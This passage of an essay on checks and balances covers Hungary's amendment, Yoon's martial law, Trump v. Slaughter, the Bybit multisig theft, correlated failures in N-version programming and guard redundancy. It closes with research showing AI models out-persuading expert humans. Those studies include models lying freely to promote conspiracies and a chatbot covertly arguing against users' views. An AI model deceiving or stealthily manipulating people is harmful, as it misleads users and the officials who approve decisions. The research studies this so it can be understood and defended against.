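About 70% of Hungarians supported Sulyok's removal, according to Gizińska, but several groups that had long criticised Fidesz objected to how parliament did it. Human Rights Watch (2026) complained that the public had only five days to comment. The Hungarian Helsinki Committee's *Draft 17th Amendment to the Fundamental Law* (2026) asked for more time and argued that the government should follow every procedural rule, partly so that the officials who had dismantled the rule of law could not use procedure to block its restoration. Both groups accepted the aim of restoring the rule of law but feared that any future two-thirds majority could use the same method to remove officials it disliked.

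Defenders of the amendment can reply that leaving the appointees in place would have let the defeated party keep vetoes it had given itself. Several of the changes also limit Tisza's own power, because a freer court can now strike down Tisza's budgets. But Fidesz and Tisza both showed that 133 votes in one chamber can remove almost any check in Hungary. The most important reform may therefore be the more proportional electoral system that Tisza was still planning in July, under which one party would rarely win two-thirds of the seats. HNonline.sk's *Maďarsku hrozí ústavný chaos. Tisza už chystá reformu, ktorá zmení politické pravidlá* (2026) reported that the plan was meant to prevent such a concentration of power.

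### Six hours in Seoul

South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, did not control the legislature, because opposition parties had won 192 of the National Assembly's 300 seats in April 2024. Yoon declared martial law on television at about 10:27 p.m. on 3 December, accusing the opposition of paralysing the government by repeatedly impeaching officials and cutting the budget. A military decree issued at 11 p.m. banned all political activity, including the Assembly's.

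The constitution requires the president to end martial law if a majority of all members of the Assembly demand it. The demand needed 151 votes, and members had to be in the chamber to cast them.

Police closed the gates, let members with identification through for about half an hour, then closed them again. Some members climbed the fence, including the 67-year-old speaker, Woo Won-shik. Special forces arrived by helicopter shortly before midnight and broke into the main building through its windows. Staff blocked the corridors with furniture and sprayed soldiers with fire extinguishers, while a crowd outside obstructed vehicles and watched the troops.

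At about 1 a.m., the 190 members who had reached the chamber voted unanimously to end martial law. Eighteen of them belonged to Yoon's party. The troops began to withdraw, and at about 4:30 a.m. Yoon announced that he would lift the decree.

If soldiers had kept 40 of those 190 members out, the vote would have fallen one short. Several officers later testified that their superiors had wanted them to do so. Kwak Jong-keun, who commanded the special forces, said Yoon had told him by telephone to break down the doors and bring the members out. Kwak did not carry out the order. Colonel Cho Sung-hyun of the capital's defence command said he had received a similar order and told reinforcements not to cross the bridge towards the Assembly. Another officer in that command had delayed the helicopters by withholding permission to enter restricted airspace. Yoon denied ordering anyone to drag members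 out.

The written rule and the refusals depended on each other. Under the rule, a vote of 151 members would make the soldiers' mission unlawful, which gave a hesitant officer a reason to wait for the vote. But without the delays, the vote might not have happened. In its later ruling on Yoon's impeachment, the Constitutional Court credited the Assembly's quick vote to citizens' resistance and to the passive way soldiers and police had carried out their orders.

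An order needs cooperation at each level of command, so reluctant subordinates can block it even though no constitution gives them a veto. If an order must pass through five people who each comply 80% of the time, and their choices are independent, it gets through only 33% of the time. In practice, soldiers watch one another and the crowd, so they may all refuse or all obey. This protection would weaken if AI systems replaced the people who carry out orders.

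### Impeachment and trial

Removing Yoon took much longer. Impeachment needed 200 votes, so at least eight members of his party had to join the opposition. On 7 December, nearly all of the party's members boycotted the vote and it failed. A week later, after large protests, the Assembly impeached him by 204 votes to 85.

The Constitutional Court then had only six of its nine judges, and removing a president takes six votes, so a single dissent would have kept Yoon in office. The acting president, Han Duck-soo, refused to appoint the three judges the Assembly had elected to fill the vacancies, and the Assembly impeached him too. Han's successor appointed two of the three, and on 4 April 2025 all eight judges voted to remove Yoon.

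The way South Korea appoints its judges probably helped the court rule against Yoon. The president, the Assembly and the chief justice each choose three. Of the eight judges who heard the case, Yoon had chosen one and his party had nominated another, and both voted against him. It is hard to know how much the appointment system mattered, because the evidence was unusually clear. Millions of people had watched live as soldiers entered the Assembly. But none of the three could have filled the court alone before the case began, as a two-thirds majority could in Hungary.

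In February 2026, a Seoul court convicted Yoon of leading an insurrection and sentenced him to life in prison and his defence minister, Kim Yong-hyun, to 30 years. Another court had sentenced Han to 23 years in January. Yoon appealed. The convictions may make future officers less willing to obey such an order, although a president who expects prison after leaving office has more reason to try to stay in power.

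Only 18 of the 108 members of Yoon's party voted against martial law that night. If the party had held a majority of seats, the Assembly might never have reached 151 votes. Yoon's failure therefore does not show that an elected legislature will always stop a president.

### Protection from dismissal in the United States

American presidents appoint the heads of federal agencies with the Senate's consent. For about 90 years, Congress could limit the president's power to dismiss members of some commissions. President Franklin Roosevelt fired William Humphrey from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) over policy, though the law allowed dismissal only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". In *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935), the Supreme Court ruled for Humphrey's estate, reasoning that the commission's work was partly legislative and partly judicial.

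Congress designed the FTC so that no president could quickly take it over. Its five members serve staggered seven-year terms, and no more than three may belong to one party. About three terms expire during a president's four years, so a new president would normally gain control gradually and still face two members from outside their party.

In March 2025, President Donald Trump fired the Federal Trade Commission's two Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, saying their service was inconsistent with the administration's priorities. Slaughter sued. On 29 June 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court upheld her dismissal by six votes to three in *Trump v. Slaughter* and overruled what remained of *Humphrey's Executor*.

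Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to one president, who answers to voters for how officials use it. The FTC writes binding rules, brings lawsuits and decides cases under about 80 laws, and Roberts held that all of this is executive work. He argued that voters cannot tell whom to blame if the president cannot dismiss the people who do it, and quoted Alexander Hamilton's warning that having several executives "tends to conceal faults and destroy responsibility". He also argued that agencies free of the president often become more obedient to Congress and its members.

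Roberts could also cite Madison, who told Congress in 1789 that executive officers should form a "chain of dependence" leading to the president and, through him, to the public. Madison wanted separation between the branches, but not necessarily within one. But Justice Sonia Sotomayor pointed out in her dissent that Madison made an exception that same year. He thought there might be strong reasons to protect the Treasury's comptroller, whose duties resembled a judge's.

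Sotomayor argued that the other safeguards lose their force without protection from dismissal. A president can fire everyone in the seats reserved for the other party and can end a seven-year term at any time. She pointed to the FTC, which had only two members left. Two days after the ruling, those two voted 2–0 to advance the commission's proposed statement on state AI laws. They may sincerely have favoured it, but no Democrat was there to argue against it or publish a dissent.

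The power to dismiss affects more people than the power to appoint. An appointment fills one vacant seat, but every member the president can fire, including those chosen by an earlier president, has to consider the president's reaction to each vote. A company that wants favours from several agencies may then need to win over only the president or a trusted adviser.

An industry can still capture a commission that is independent of the president by influencing its members or offering them jobs later, and protection from dismissal would keep those members in place. A president elected to clean up such an agency could now replace them at once. An elected president who changes an agency's lawful priorities has not captured it, but the president could also use the agency to punish critics or reward friends, and fewer officials would be able to refuse.

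### What followed the ruling

The Supreme Court left one large exception, for the Federal Reserve. On the same day, in *Trump v. Cook*, it let Lisa Cook stay on the Federal Reserve Board, which sets interest rates, while her lawsuit continued. Trump had tried to fire her over mortgage fraud she allegedly committed before her appointment. Cook denied the allegation, and *Supreme Court says Fed's Cook can keep her job for now* (Sherman, 2026) reports her view that the real issue was her refusal to yield to political pressure on interest rates. The vote was five to four, according to the National Constitution Center. The majority relied on the central bank's distinct history, and the dissent in *Slaughter* asked why only agencies that manage money should be treated differently.

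*Supreme Court tees up new test of FERC's political independence* (Farah, 2026) reported in July that the federal energy regulator was still operating as it had before the ruling, though its commissioners could now lose their jobs at any time. A former chairman of the regulator wrote in Notice & Comment, a blog of the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, that he expected the decision to politicise commissions and make regulation less predictable, although he was attracted to the principle that the president should control the executive branch.

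Dismissals can also stop an agency from acting, because many boards need a minimum number of members, called a quorum, to make decisions. Trump had already left several agencies without a quorum before the ruling, according to another post on Notice & Comment. A president who opposes an agency's mission can therefore block its work without asking Congress to repeal the law behind it.

That makes it hard for Congress to repair the checks. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) suggests requiring a quorum or a supermajority of commissioners, so that an agency usually needs the consent of at least one minority-party commissioner. Suppose a five-member commission needs four votes and the president fires both minority members. If the rule counts only sitting members, the president can get around it. If it counts all five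 seats, the commission can't act until someone fills a vacancy, which suits a president who wants no regulation.

Congress could also take back some of the agencies' powers. Justice Neil Gorsuch agreed with the majority but warned that the president now controlled legislative and judicial powers that Congress had given to supposedly independent bodies. He wanted to return those powers to Congress and the courts. A president would probably veto such a law, though, and Congress would have to override the veto.

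### Do more veto players protect democracy?

Political scientists have tested whether having more veto players protects a democracy and whether it produces a deadlock that destroys it. In *Veto Players and the Rule of Law in Emerging Democracies* (2004), Josephine Andrews and Gabriella Montinola found that new democracies with more veto players tended to have a stronger rule of law. They argued that the more veto players there are, the harder it is for them to agree to take bribes together, much as one would expect from the pⁿ argument.

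*Presidential Hegemony and Democratic Backsliding in Latin America, 1925–2016* (2019), by Aníbal Pérez-Liñán, Nicolás Schmidt and Daniela Vairo, found that democracy was more likely to deteriorate when presidents dominated both the legislature and the courts. Hungary has a parliamentary system, but it fits this pattern because Orbán's party controlled both institutions.

The fear of deadlock comes mainly from Juan Linz. In *The Perils of Presidentialism* (1990), he argued that when a president and a legislature disagree, each can claim to represent the voters, and neither can easily remove the other. If the conflict continues, the president may break the rules or the army may step in. In April 1992, Peru's president, Alberto Fujimori, whose party held a minority of seats in Congress, closed it and suspended the courts. Yoon also blamed an obstructive legislature.

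Presidential democracies have broken down more often than parliamentary ones. But José Antonio Cheibub's *Presidentialism, Parliamentarism, and Democracy* (2007) attributes the difference largely to history, because countries with a record of military rule were more likely to adopt presidential systems. Cheibub found that democracy was not noticeably more likely to collapse when the president lacked a legislative majority. Leaders seem to use deadlock as an excuse for seizing power more often than deadlock helps them seize it.

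None of these studies can establish how much an added veto player protects democracy. Countries that share power widely may also differ in wealth, party systems or political habits that help democracy survive. A leader who is dismantling a democracy removes veto players in the process, so a low count can be a result of breakdown as well as a cause. Hungary had a powerful Constitutional Court in 2009, but a study that measured the country's veto players in 2013 would have found them weakened by the process the study was meant to explain.

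Peru and South Korea also show that a count of institutions leaves out public and military support. Both presidents faced a hostile legislature and sent troops to stop it from meeting. Fujimori had the army's support and very high approval in polls, and he stayed in power for eight more years. Yoon had neither the public's support nor enough officers willing to clear the chamber.

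## The Bybit theft of 2025 and tests of independent backups

Companies also split the power to approve, most simply by requiring several people to sign a large payment. On 21 February 2025, the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit lost about $1.5 billion in a transfer that its own executives had signed. The FBI's *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025) blamed the North Korean government. The signers seem to have been honest, but the software they all relied on showed them false information about what they were signing.

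### Three signatures and one display

Bybit was moving ether, a digital currency, out of an account it kept offline for safety. The transfer required signatures from its chief executive, Ben Zhou, and two other executives, according to the Oman Observer's *A $1.5 billion hack* (2025), a republished New York Times article. On the day of the theft, Bybit (2025) announced that an attack had "masked the signing interface" during a routine transfer. The executives thought they were approving that transfer, but their signatures gave the thieves control of the account. Half an hour after Zhou signed, his chief financial officer phoned to say the ether was gone.

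Six days later, Bybit reported that outside investigators had found no sign of a break-in at Bybit itself. The false display came from software that another company supplied. The Safe Ecosystem Foundation (2025), which promotes that software, called the transfer a "disguised malicious transaction" and promised an industry-wide effort to make transactions easier to verify.

CSIS's *The ByBit Heist and the Future of U.S. Crypto Regulation* explains that Bybit required several signatures to avoid a single point of failure. The rule protected well against one dishonest signer, who could not move the money alone. It also helped against a careless signer if a colleague could see the mistake. But it offered almost no protection against a display that showed false information, which could mislead ten signers as easily as three.

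The signers could also check the transfer on their separate hardware devices, but Communications of the ACM's *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft* reports that they approved it without verifying its full details there. Such devices often show transactions as code that few people can read. Bruikman (2026), in *Clear Signing*, treats approving unreadable transactions, or "blind signing", as a structural flaw that contributed to the loss. A second source of information protects approvers only if they can understand it and do use it.

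At Bybit, one mistaken approval that looked routine gave the thieves control of the account, so they needed no further signatures. Hungary's governing party gained a similar advantage when it used its two-thirds majority to change how parliament chose judges. Decisions about who will approve later decisions therefore deserve more checking than routine ones.

### Twenty-seven programs for one task

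Software engineers had tested the value of separate checks in the 1980s, under much better controlled conditions. They studied N-version programming, in which several people or teams write the same program separately and a computer takes the majority answer. Backup hardware works well against wear because separate parts tend to wear out at different times. But software doesn't wear out, and Eckhardt and colleagues warned in *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* that engineers could not assume design faults would be independent in the same way. Algirdas Avizienis, a leading advocate of N-version programming, called it a "fundamental conjecture" that programmers working separately would rarely make coinciding errors.

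Knight and Leveson published their test of independence in 1986 as *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at two American universities, about 3,000 miles apart, wrote 27 programs to one specification. Each program used 241 yes-or-no conditions to determine whether to launch a missile. After checking each program on 200 inputs, Knight and Leveson ran all of them on a million more.

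The programs were individually very reliable. Six never failed, and the average program failed on about 700 of the million inputs. But two or more programs failed on the same input in 1,255 cases, about ten times as many as expected if the programs had failed independently.

Majority voting still helped. Groups of three programs gave a wrong majority on about 40 inputs per million on average, compared with 700 for a single program. If failures had been independent, the figure would have been about one, so an engineer who assumed independence would have underestimated the remaining risk by a factor of about 40.

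The programmers had not copied one another, and many of the faults that made programs fail together looked unrelated, sometimes occurring in different parts of the code. Some inputs were harder to handle correctly, so different programmers made different mistakes that caused failures on the same inputs.

Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee had described this effect mathematically in 1985. Let d be the chance that a randomly chosen program fails on a particular input. The chance that two separately written programs both fail is the average of d² over all inputs, which equals the variance of d plus the square of its average. The variance is positive unless every input is equally hard, so joint failures are more common than they would be if the programs failed independently. Suppose that 1% of inputs are hard, and that each program has a 7% chance of failing on each hard input and never fails on the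 rest. Each program then fails on an average of 700 inputs per million, as in the experiment. Two programs both fail on an average of 49 per million, a hundred times the 0.49 expected if their failures were independent.

A committee can have the same problem even if its members receive no shared briefing and have no contact with each other. If a proposal's flaw is hard for anyone to spot, reviewers working separately will all tend to miss it.

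### The dispute over the experiment

Avizienis and three of his former students, John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph, attacked the study. They argued that it was a small class project, that 200 acceptance tests were too few and that the students had not followed a disciplined method. They thought a more rigorous process would have removed most of the faults before the programs ran.

In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that the students had also tested their own programs, and that these programs were more reliable than those in the critics' experiments for which failure rates existed. The critics' larger study had reported few identical faults but had not tested whether failures coincided. Its 64-page specification also dictated many design details, which left the programmers less room to differ. Knight and Leveson's specification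 was six pages long and described only what the program should do.

The strongest part of the reply is a replication by a NASA-led team that included Kelly. The team ran 20 programs, written at four universities, on 921,000 inputs and also rejected the hypothesis that the programs fail independently. Voting among three programs again helped, cutting the average failure rate from 0.6% to 0.02%.

Knight and Leveson conceded that professionals might have produced different results, but doubted that professionals' failures would coincide less. One student with more than ten years of professional experience made faults that caused failures on the same inputs as the faults of a student with none. Knight and Leveson also limited their conclusion to the program they studied. We can't predict from their experiments how strongly errors will coincide in another program, let alone in a committee, but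 the experiments do show that working separately is not enough to make errors independent.

The shortfall matters most where engineers need extreme reliability. American aviation regulators allow critical systems on airliners about one catastrophic failure per billion hours. A billion hours is more than 100,000 years, so nobody can establish such a rate by testing one aircraft. Multiplying the failure rates of several programs can give a figure that low, but the figure is valid only if the programs fail independently. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* argues that experiments cannot justify assuming independence at these levels. The question has become practical again because AI has made extra versions of a program cheap, as The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) points out.

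### Estimating shared failures and designing against them

Safety engineers estimate how often backups fail together instead of assuming they never do. The simplest method, the beta-factor model from the 1970s, assigns a share β of each component's failures to causes that disable all the copies at once, much like the common cause c among approvers.

Suppose a cooling pump fails to start one time in 100, and 10% of those failures have a shared cause. Two identical pumps will both fail about once in 925 attempts, compared with once in 10,000 if their failures were independent. Adding a third identical pump reduces the risk that all of them fail by only about 7%, while halving β, the share of failures with a shared cause, reduces it by about 45%.

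Analysts estimate β by searching maintenance records for occasions when several components failed for the same reason. These events are rare at any one plant, so American regulators pool records from many. Where records are thin, engineers can use a checklist in the international standard IEC 61508 to score factors such as how far apart the components are, how much their designs differ and whether staff maintain them at different times. The beta-factor model assumes that a shared cause disables all the components, so more elaborate models also estimate how often it disables two, three or four. Few organisations keep comparable records of the errors their approvers make together.

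Engineers can lower β by making backups different from one another. Identical backups protect against random wear, but they share any design flaw and often the same location. *With safety and security, more can be less* (Norman 2004) describes a DC-10 airliner whose redundant hydraulic lines all ran through one section that was damaged. In the best-known accident of this kind, in 1989, the crew could no longer move the control surfaces. They steered by varying the thrust of the two remaining engines, which did not depend on the hydraulics, and 184 of the 296 people on board survived the crash landing.

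Many nuclear plants have backups that work on different principles. Canadian-designed CANDU reactors have two main shutdown systems, one that drops rods into the core and another that injects a liquid to absorb neutrons. Each has its own sensors, so a faulty reading in one should not disable the other. The Airbus A320 has two types of flight-control computer from different manufacturers. Boeing used three kinds of processor in the 777's main flight computers to protect against a faulty chip, but they all run the same source code, so a mistake in the program could affect all of them.

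Two checks that use different methods can fail together less often than independent checks would. Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller showed in 1989 that this happens with two programs if the inputs that are hard for one tend to be easy for the other. By the same reasoning, an accountant and an engineer may protect a company better than two excellent accountants, even if the engineer is a worse judge of most proposals.

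### When the backups are people

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many experts wanted more guards at American nuclear facilities. The political scientist Scott Sagan (2004) warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* that adding guards could make the facilities less secure. Unlike spare pumps, guards know about one another and change their behaviour.

Sagan's first concern was that an added component can cause a failure that brings down all the others. A second engine keeps an aircraft flying if the first one stops, but it could also catch fire. An added guard could likewise be a traitor. If each guard has a 1% chance of helping attackers, the chance of having at least one who would is about 5% in a force of five and 18% in a force of twenty. Bunn and Sagan's *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* cites a database in which guards committed 41% of insider thefts at guarded non-nuclear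 facilities.

Guards may also try less hard because they expect colleagues to act, which Sagan called social shirking. Signers can do the same if each assumes that another has read the document. Finally, managers who feel protected by backups may take more risks, a problem he called overcompensation. For example, NASA managers kept flying space shuttles despite damage to a rubber seal in the booster rockets, partly because they trusted a second seal behind it. On a cold morning in January 1986, both seals failed in one of the booster joints on *Challenger*.

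In *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, Bunn (2004) agreed that guards affect one another but defended larger forces. With enough guards, a facility can require two people to be present for every critical task. If twenty guards work in ten fixed pairs and each has a 1% chance of being a traitor, the chance that at least one pair consists of two traitors is only about 0.1%. One traitor also matters less in a gunfight if the other nineteen guards are loyal. Guards who expect to lose may run away, so a larger force could make each guard more willing to fight.

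Bunn also showed how much Sagan's illustration of shirking depended on an assumed number. Sagan assumed that one guard is 75% effective and that each added guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. Bunn instead multiplied everyone's effectiveness by 0.85 or 0.95 for each added guard. The table gives the chance that at least one guard succeeds, assuming that, apart from shirking, guards succeed or fail independently.

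| Guards | Subtract 15 points | Multiply by 0.85 | Multiply by 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

No public data showed which column was closest to the truth, so Bunn proposed using the mock attacks that nuclear facilities already held to find out. Apostolakis (2004), in *Redundancy and nuclear security*, went further and called redundancy, as Sagan discussed it, "of little relevance" to nuclear security. One reason was that one guard often can't do the whole job, so the others are not really spares.

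Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, later simulated a guard force and found support for Sagan's concerns about traitors and shirking. Overcompensation alone did not make added guards backfire, but it left the system more vulnerable to traitors. The simulation shows that Sagan's argument is consistent, but its equations assume the effects in dispute, so it can't be used to estimate how strong they are at a real plant. Bunn's exercises would be better evidence, although guards who know they are being tested may shirk less.

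### A separate way to look

We can ask of any approval system whether each approver can independently observe what they are approving. Bybit's three signers had separate keys but relied on the same display, whereas the two shutdown systems in a CANDU reactor have separate sensors.

The Wilson Center's *The Bybit Heist* lists checks that could have helped Bybit, such as previewing a transfer's effects, reading the raw transaction instead of the display, and delaying large withdrawals. If one signer had used separate software that exposed 90% of false displays, and had refused to sign whenever the two programs disagreed, the risk from a false display would have fallen by 90%. Adding signers who used the original software would have reduced the risk far less.

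Bybit's *The Billion-Dollar Heist and What It Means for Crypto Security* (2025) reported more than 50 new security measures by June 2025, including expert supervision of the whole authorisation process. How much the supervision helps depends on whether the experts view each transaction independently. In May 2026, an Ethereum working group launched an open standard for describing transactions in readable form, which Bruikman presented as a way to end blind signing. The standard should help signers notice a suspicious transfer. But its descriptions come from a registry, so all the signers could be misled again if their software relied on the same faulty entry.

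Payments are relatively easy to check, because a signer with the right tools can see where the money will go. But legislators and regulators often have to approve policies whose effects nobody can observe yet. They can check some of the facts themselves, but for the rest they depend on arguments, and one persuasive source could supply those arguments to all of them.

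## Experiments matching AI against expert human persuaders

Approvers had to deal with skilled advocates long before AI. Copies of one model can talk to every approver at once. Experiments can test whether each copy would also persuade better than a human lobbyist, and researchers have run several large ones since 2025.

### From rough parity to a lead

Early results suggested that AI and people were about equally persuasive. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled seven studies with 17,422 participants and found almost no average difference. But the results varied widely, and the average combined very different tests. Five of the 12 comparisons used GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, which were already old, and seven used a single written message instead of a conversation.

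Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, ran three experiments in which 76,977 British adults took part and 19 models argued about 707 political issues. Talking with GPT-4o shifted people's views 41% more than reading a 200-word message it had written. Models told only to be as persuasive as possible shifted views by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, while models told to provide facts and evidence shifted them by 10.6 points. The methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

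Tailoring the argument to each person's views and background added less than half a point on average. A sponsor would therefore gain little from researching each approver, because much the same facts persuade most people. This also makes it more likely that a common cause could sway several approvers.

The sponsor also would not need the best model. Hackenburg and colleagues generated at least 12 possible replies at each turn and used a second model to pick the one most likely to persuade. With this method, a small model that anyone can download shifted views by about 9 points, compared with 6 without it. That was as much as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

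No human persuaders took part in that study. The same research group, based mainly at the UK government's AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, added them in a later study.

### Debaters, canvassers and a neutral chat

*AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, June 2026) reports four experiments in which AI and human persuaders tried to persuade 6,923 people across 18,978 conversations. The researchers registered their plans before collecting data and later added a follow-up survey. Participants came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and chatted by text without being told whether the persuader was an AI or a human.

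The first three experiments covered ten British policy proposals. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation that typically lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with ChatGPT about a non-political topic, and each persuader's effect is the difference from that group. The AI persuaders included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, and all had instructions to rely on information.

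The human persuaders ranged from ordinary Prolific users to some of the world's best debaters. The 87 "selected" laypeople were among the best performers in a tournament with 1,154 entrants. All 56 debaters had reached at least the semi-final of a major international competition, and four had been world champions. The debaters chose the ten proposals. The 19 canvassers came from a British fundraising company, had typically held about 10,000 such conversations in their careers, and earned £140 an hour. The best performers among the debaters, the canvassers and the selected laypeople could win up to £1,000.

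| Persuaders | Number | Preparation | Shift compared with control (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Selected laypeople | 87 | About 13 tournament conversations | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | A week's notice of the proposals | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | About 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Coached debaters | 43 | About 8 more hours with a coaching tool | 9.7 | 4.1 |

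The coached debaters had returned for the second experiment after practising against the AI that had beaten them. They could also look at their old conversations and see what the AI would have written at each point. Their improvement over their own earlier results, about one point, was small enough to be chance. (AI's lead over them comes from a slightly different analysis, so the last two columns do not add up to exactly the same AI total in every row.)

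No individual did better than the AI average. Of the 275 human persuaders in the first two experiments, the best was a coached debater with an estimated 9.9 points, four points below AI. The method pulls each person's estimate towards their group's average, which could hide an exceptional persuader. But when Hackenburg and colleagues removed that adjustment, only three of 318 estimates were significantly above AI's, fewer than the roughly 16 expected by chance.

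In the fourth experiment, participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children, a charity for which the canvassers' company had raised more than £800,000. Compared with a neutral chat, the canvassers increased the average donation by 7 pence and AI by 21 pence. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, an article for the research group Forethought, objects that people may decide differently about real donations than about fractions of a pound. The canvassers also had to work by text, without the eye contact and tone of voice they could use in person.

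### Speed and the number of claims

The debaters wrote about 54 words per reply and took about 95 seconds, while AI wrote 294 words and took under a second. In the second experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues also tested AI with replies of about 55 words and delays of about 92 seconds. Under these conditions, AI no longer had a measurable lead over the coached debaters. The estimated difference was 0.0 points, with a margin of error of about 1.7 either way.

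The researchers think AI was more persuasive mainly because it made more factual claims. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation at full speed and about 12 when slowed down. Slowing it also lowered participants' ratings of its arguments and of how much they had learned by about 12 points each, and their enjoyment by about half as much. Across 13 groups of human and AI conversations, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness. After adjusting for the number of claims, the researchers found no clear difference in persuasiveness between AI and people.

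This evidence is strong but not conclusive, because the researchers did not vary the number of claims separately from the length and speed of the replies. They also can't tell why more claims persuade. Each claim may add a little, a longer list may be more likely to include the argument that matters to a particular reader, or people may take a long list as a sign of a strong case.

The chat rules may have exaggerated AI's lead over a real lobbyist. To keep AI-written text out of the human replies, the software blocked pasting, and human persuaders could not type while waiting for an answer. A lobbyist can bring a prepared brief with dozens of claims. But a brief can't address a reader's particular doubts, which may be why GPT-4o was less persuasive in a written message than in conversation.

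A committee could limit the length of submissions and the pace of replies. Judging by this experiment, such limits might make an AI advocate no more persuasive than a well-prepared champion debater, though it could still shift opinions by almost ten points.

Participants were very poor at noticing false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with whether participants felt the persuader had lied or made things up. Inaccurate claims were also as closely linked as accurate ones to participants feeling they had learned a lot.

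In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans each discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a model that argued for or against it. When the models were free to lie, they could raise belief substantially as well as lower it, and people who heard the case for the conspiracy reported more trust in AI afterwards. Telling the model to use only accurate information made it much worse at promoting conspiracies, but a sponsor who wants to deceive will not give that instruction. Correcting the false claims afterwards reversed the effect, and a committee can arrange corrections without the sponsor's cooperation.

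### Five opponents

Hackenburg and colleagues also measured how many people switched from opposing a proposal to supporting it, which a sponsor seeking votes can't infer from the average shift of 13 points. After talking to AI, 48% of initial opponents switched, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to the various groups of human persuaders.

Suppose all five members of a committee oppose a proposal, each has one conversation, and they vote immediately afterward. The table gives the sponsor's chances if the members change their minds independently and if their reactions are correlated (ρ = 0.26), as in the earlier example of proposals that vary in how convincing they are.

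| Persuader | Each opponent won over | At least three of five, independent | All five, independent | All five, ρ = 0.26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 48% | 46% | 2.5% | 12% |
| Most successful human group | 34% | 22% | 0.5% | 5% |
| Least successful human group | 24% | 9% | 0.1% | 2.5% |

Under majority rule, a five-member committee that begins unanimously opposed would approve the proposal 46% of the time if members react independently, and 47% of the time if their reactions are correlated at ρ = 0.26. Requiring all five votes protects much better, but the chance that AI wins all five could range from 2.5%, if members react independently, to 48%, if they always react alike.

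If committee members react independently, AI's advantage over a human persuader grows with each vote the sponsor needs. AI is 1.4 to 2 times as likely as the human groups to win over one opponent, but 6 to 30 times as likely to win over all five. If their reactions are correlated, AI is only about 2 to 5 times as likely to win over all five, although the committee is less safe overall.

Officials may be harder to persuade than the participants, who had chosen to join a paid study and faced no consequences for changing their minds. Officials may have party positions, voters to answer to and staff who check claims. They also tend to know more about the issue, but knowledge reduced AI's lead over human persuaders only modestly, from 7.0 points among less knowledgeable participants to 5.4 among more knowledgeable ones. Officials usually discuss a proposal before voting, and a group's judgement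 may differ from five private opinions.

Officials would probably know they were talking to an AI, but that may not protect them. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which every participant argued with an AI, but some believed it was a person. Those who knew it was an AI argued back less and changed their minds more, apparently because they saw no point in trying to persuade it. The topics were mild, such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening, so people with more at stake might well argue back.

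An opponent whom AI persuades to agree mildly on a survey may still be unwilling to vote yes. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues asked 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions and to donate money. AI conversations raised the share who signed by 13 percentage points in one experiment and 20 in another. But the AI instructions that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures, and the instruction to supply facts about the issue produced the fewest. AI mostly changed the opinions of people who had not supported the cause, while the signatures it gained came mostly from people who already did.

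### Waiting periods and second votes

Most of the effect wears off. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues resurveyed 2,782 people from the first three experiments, five to ten months after their conversations. AI had shifted these people's views by 12.9 points, and 1.9 points remained. Human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. Neither AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision after about four and a half months.

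In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found that 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's persuasive effect remained after a month. If the same held for the newer models, a committee that waited a month before voting would still be about 5 points more favourable than without the conversations.

A long waiting period could therefore remove much of a persuader's advantage, and it would give others time to correct false claims. A second vote could do the same. Sweden, for example, usually amends its constitution only after two votes in parliament with an election between them. But a second vote comes too late if control has already passed after the first, as it did when the executives signed at Bybit. Delay also weakens the case for good proposals, because people forget sound arguments too.

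One objection is that the sponsor can keep arguing while the committee waits. An AI that officials use every day could make its case repeatedly, including on the morning of the second vote.

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested whether a chatbot could change the minds of 3,160 American voters. For the first four weeks, they paid participants to get used to the chatbot through weekly tasks such as planning trips and checking political claims. For the next eight weeks, some participants used a version that, whenever the subject fitted naturally, quietly argued against their view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. Others used an ordinary version and had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

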